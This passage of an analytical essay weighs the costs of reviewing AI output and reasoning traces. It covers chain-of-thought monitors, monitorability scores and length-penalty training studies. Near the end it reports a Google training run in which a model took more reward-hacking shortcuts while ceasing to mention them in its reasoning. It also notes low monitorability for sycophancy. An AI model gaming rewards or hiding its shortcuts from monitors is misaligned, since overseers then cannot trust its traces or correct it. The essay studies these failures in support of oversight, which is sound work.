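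These models are long superseded, and newer ones may win far more often. But even a model that always won would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing its work. An ordinary check may take less time, since the graders were comparing at least two pieces of work.

The rework figure is probably too high as well. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing results, they most often judged them "acceptable but subpar" and rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If the expert had to redo only those, the speed-up would be about 2.2.

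Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which belongs in the last term of the full-cost equation. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, an average loss of about $30,000 from each missed mistake would cancel the $54 that GPT-5 saved per task. The analysis also leaves out the time spent reviewing human work. This second omission favours the expert working alone.

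### Checking without reading the trace

The length of the trace makes no difference to some reviewers, such as GDPval's graders. Software can also read traces at a much lower cost than people. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) say on OpenAI's alignment blog that the company already uses software monitors to look for misbehaviour in its models' reasoning. At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens, a monitor would read one of A's traces for 0.4 cents and one of C's for 2.4 cents. C's trace still costs six times as much to read, but the difference is 2 cents instead of $30.

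Some answers take little work to check, however much work it took to find them. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. The agents found a proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

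A computer program has checked the proof by testing whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, so nobody has to read the agents' reasoning to know that the proof is valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. They may also want to read the proof to understand it.

Most of GDPval's tasks have no automatic test of whether an answer is right. A program can confirm that the figures in a spreadsheet add up, but not that a sales plan suits the client. A model's own rechecks are a weak substitute, since most of them only confirm what the model has already written. Shorter reasoning traces therefore save the most money when neither a program nor the answer alone can show whether the answer is right, and people have to read the reasoning.

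### Short traces and readable traces

A reader's effort depends on more than the number of words. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how readable a reasoning trace is by its length, repetition and how often it changes direction. It also tests whether a weaker model can successfully continue a partial trace. The paper cites earlier findings that wordy traces make weak models worse at oversight and put more strain on human readers.

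*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) tested four kinds of trace on separate groups of participants: raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and verifiably correct reasoning generated by an algorithm. The raw traces required the most mental effort and caused the most frustration, and participants found them harder to understand than the summaries and explanations.

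A summary can make a model's reasoning easier to read without shortening the reasoning itself. But a reader of the summary can't tell what it left out, and the missing part may contain a mistake. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, separately for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models of 2025 scored high on both.

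Training affects legibility even without a length penalty. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), which used the same scoring method, training a model only for correct answers lowered its legibility by 2.1 points on average, while training it only to make its reasoning reflect how it reached the answer raised legibility by 1.5. The changes are small and another language model scored legibility, so they are weak evidence of how much time a human reader would save or lose.

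### Longer traces can be easier to monitor

A short reasoning trace may leave out the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with 13 evaluations. It defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task or relied on a hint. The score is roughly the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

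The models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In almost every test, reading the trace worked much better than looking only at the model's actions and final answer. The traces were less revealing in some areas, and monitorability was very low on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI also compared models of different sizes. A large model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its work may never appear in the text. OpenAI found that it could replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort that was nearly as capable and easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computation in total, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". But OpenAI trained each size only once, one size didn't fit the trend, and the comparison doesn't account for the longer wait for the smaller model's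 answer.

Given these results, a customer who picks the model and effort setting with the lowest cost per correct answer may also be picking the one whose mistakes are hardest for a monitor to spot. If the monitor is software, reading a longer trace costs very little and the extra text may be worth having, but it may not help a weak model that has trouble following wordy text.

A cheaper way to get more text is to ask the model a follow-up question after it answers. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning they wrote in response. This generally improved monitoring, especially at low reasoning effort, and a developer could reserve it for answers that need a closer look. The models' replies helped less than the reasoning behind them. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

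### Training a model to write less

OpenAI lists length limits among the training pressures that could make reasoning traces less informative, because they encourage a model to reason less. Its comparison of effort settings can't test this. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three methods to discourage long reasoning.

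- ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed number of tokens during training. A response that would have been shorter anyway feels no pressure.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and lowers the reward for missing it in either direction.
- A group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem. If three correct ones have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the shortest earns a bonus, the middle one earns nothing extra and the longest loses reward. A wrong response never earns a bonus for being short.

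The team tested L1 at three target lengths, which makes five settings for each model and 15 in all. They then measured faithfulness and monitorability.

Faithfulness here means how much a trace helps an observer predict how a model will answer a similar question. A second model, the predictor, receives the original question and the first model's answer, then predicts the first model's answer to the similar question, both with and without the trace.

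faithfulness = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the trace raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, faithfulness is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The untrained versions had similar scores, from 30% to 38%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's traces by about 70%, and faithfulness fell from 38.4% to about 21%. But the group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, and faithfulness rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune shortened the same model's traces by 42% with no loss of faithfulness.

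Inconsistent answers explain more of the loss in faithfulness than missing text does. When a model answers the same question differently from one try to the next, no explanation can make its answers predictable. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and at 0.46 with the change in length.

Before L1 training, Olmo3-7B used patient records to predict diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no diabetes for 99% of the others. After training with a medium target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of tries for the diabetic group, about half for patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its traces still gave raised glucose as the main risk, but its answers no longer followed that rule reliably. A reviewer who read one of these traces would find a sensible explanation and could easily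 overestimate the model's reliability.

To test monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a misleading influence to the question and checked whether a monitor could tell from the trace that it had changed the answer. In the medical questions, for example, they added a sentence saying that most of the user's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Monitorability mostly held up under compression, because a model can acknowledge such an influence in one sentence and usually still did. It declined under very heavy compression, by an amount that depended on how much the traces had been shortened rather than on their final length. One model could therefore write longer traces than another and still be much harder to monitor.

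The evidence covers small models trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects. It shows that a length penalty does not always ruin a trace for oversight, and that an accurate model with short traces is not necessarily safe to deploy. The loss of consistency would be easy to miss in an ordinary benchmark that runs each question once.

### Google's training accident

A reward can also change what a model mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", here means a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases instead of solving the problem.

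Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyzes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

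If the 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. A monitor that relied on the traces would have faced about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts, while a count of suspicious words would have made the model appear to be improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the change.

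The penalty applied to discussing shortcuts, so a model could avoid it by writing the same number of tokens about something else. The accident is therefore strong evidence against punishing a model for what it admits in its trace, but only indirect evidence about length penalties. A length penalty slightly penalizes every sentence, including an admission that the model doesn't need to solve the problem. Tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that models mostly keep such admissions under moderate compression, but those models were admitting to outside influences, not to shortcuts that the training also punished.

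The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The exposure alone doesn't show that the models learned to leave things out of their reasoning.

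### Measuring cost and training against it

Counting a model's tokens after a test doesn't change the model, so its reasoning traces remain as informative to overseers as before. Cost measurements can still mislead, for example when a small budget hides a dangerous ability.

Choosing a lower effort setting changes what the model writes, though not the trained model itself. OpenAI's results suggest that a monitor will then have less information to work with. A company that lowers the setting to save money should therefore retest its monitor at the new setting or set aside some of the savings for follow-up questions.

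Penalizing length in training changes the model, so token counts and accuracy measured beforehand no longer describe it. Developers already penalize length, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. After such training, a tester needs to measure accuracy, the consistency of repeated answers and monitorability again. The damage depends on how much the reasoning traces have shrunk, so the tester also needs to know their original length.

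If a public ranking leads customers to choose models by tokens per correct answer, developers have a reason to train for shorter traces, regardless of the effect on consistency. A ranking by full cost would give them much less reason to do so. Generation accounted for 76 cents of GPT-5's $307 cost on GDPval, so a developer could lower that total far more by improving the results, or making them quicker to review, than by shortening the trace.
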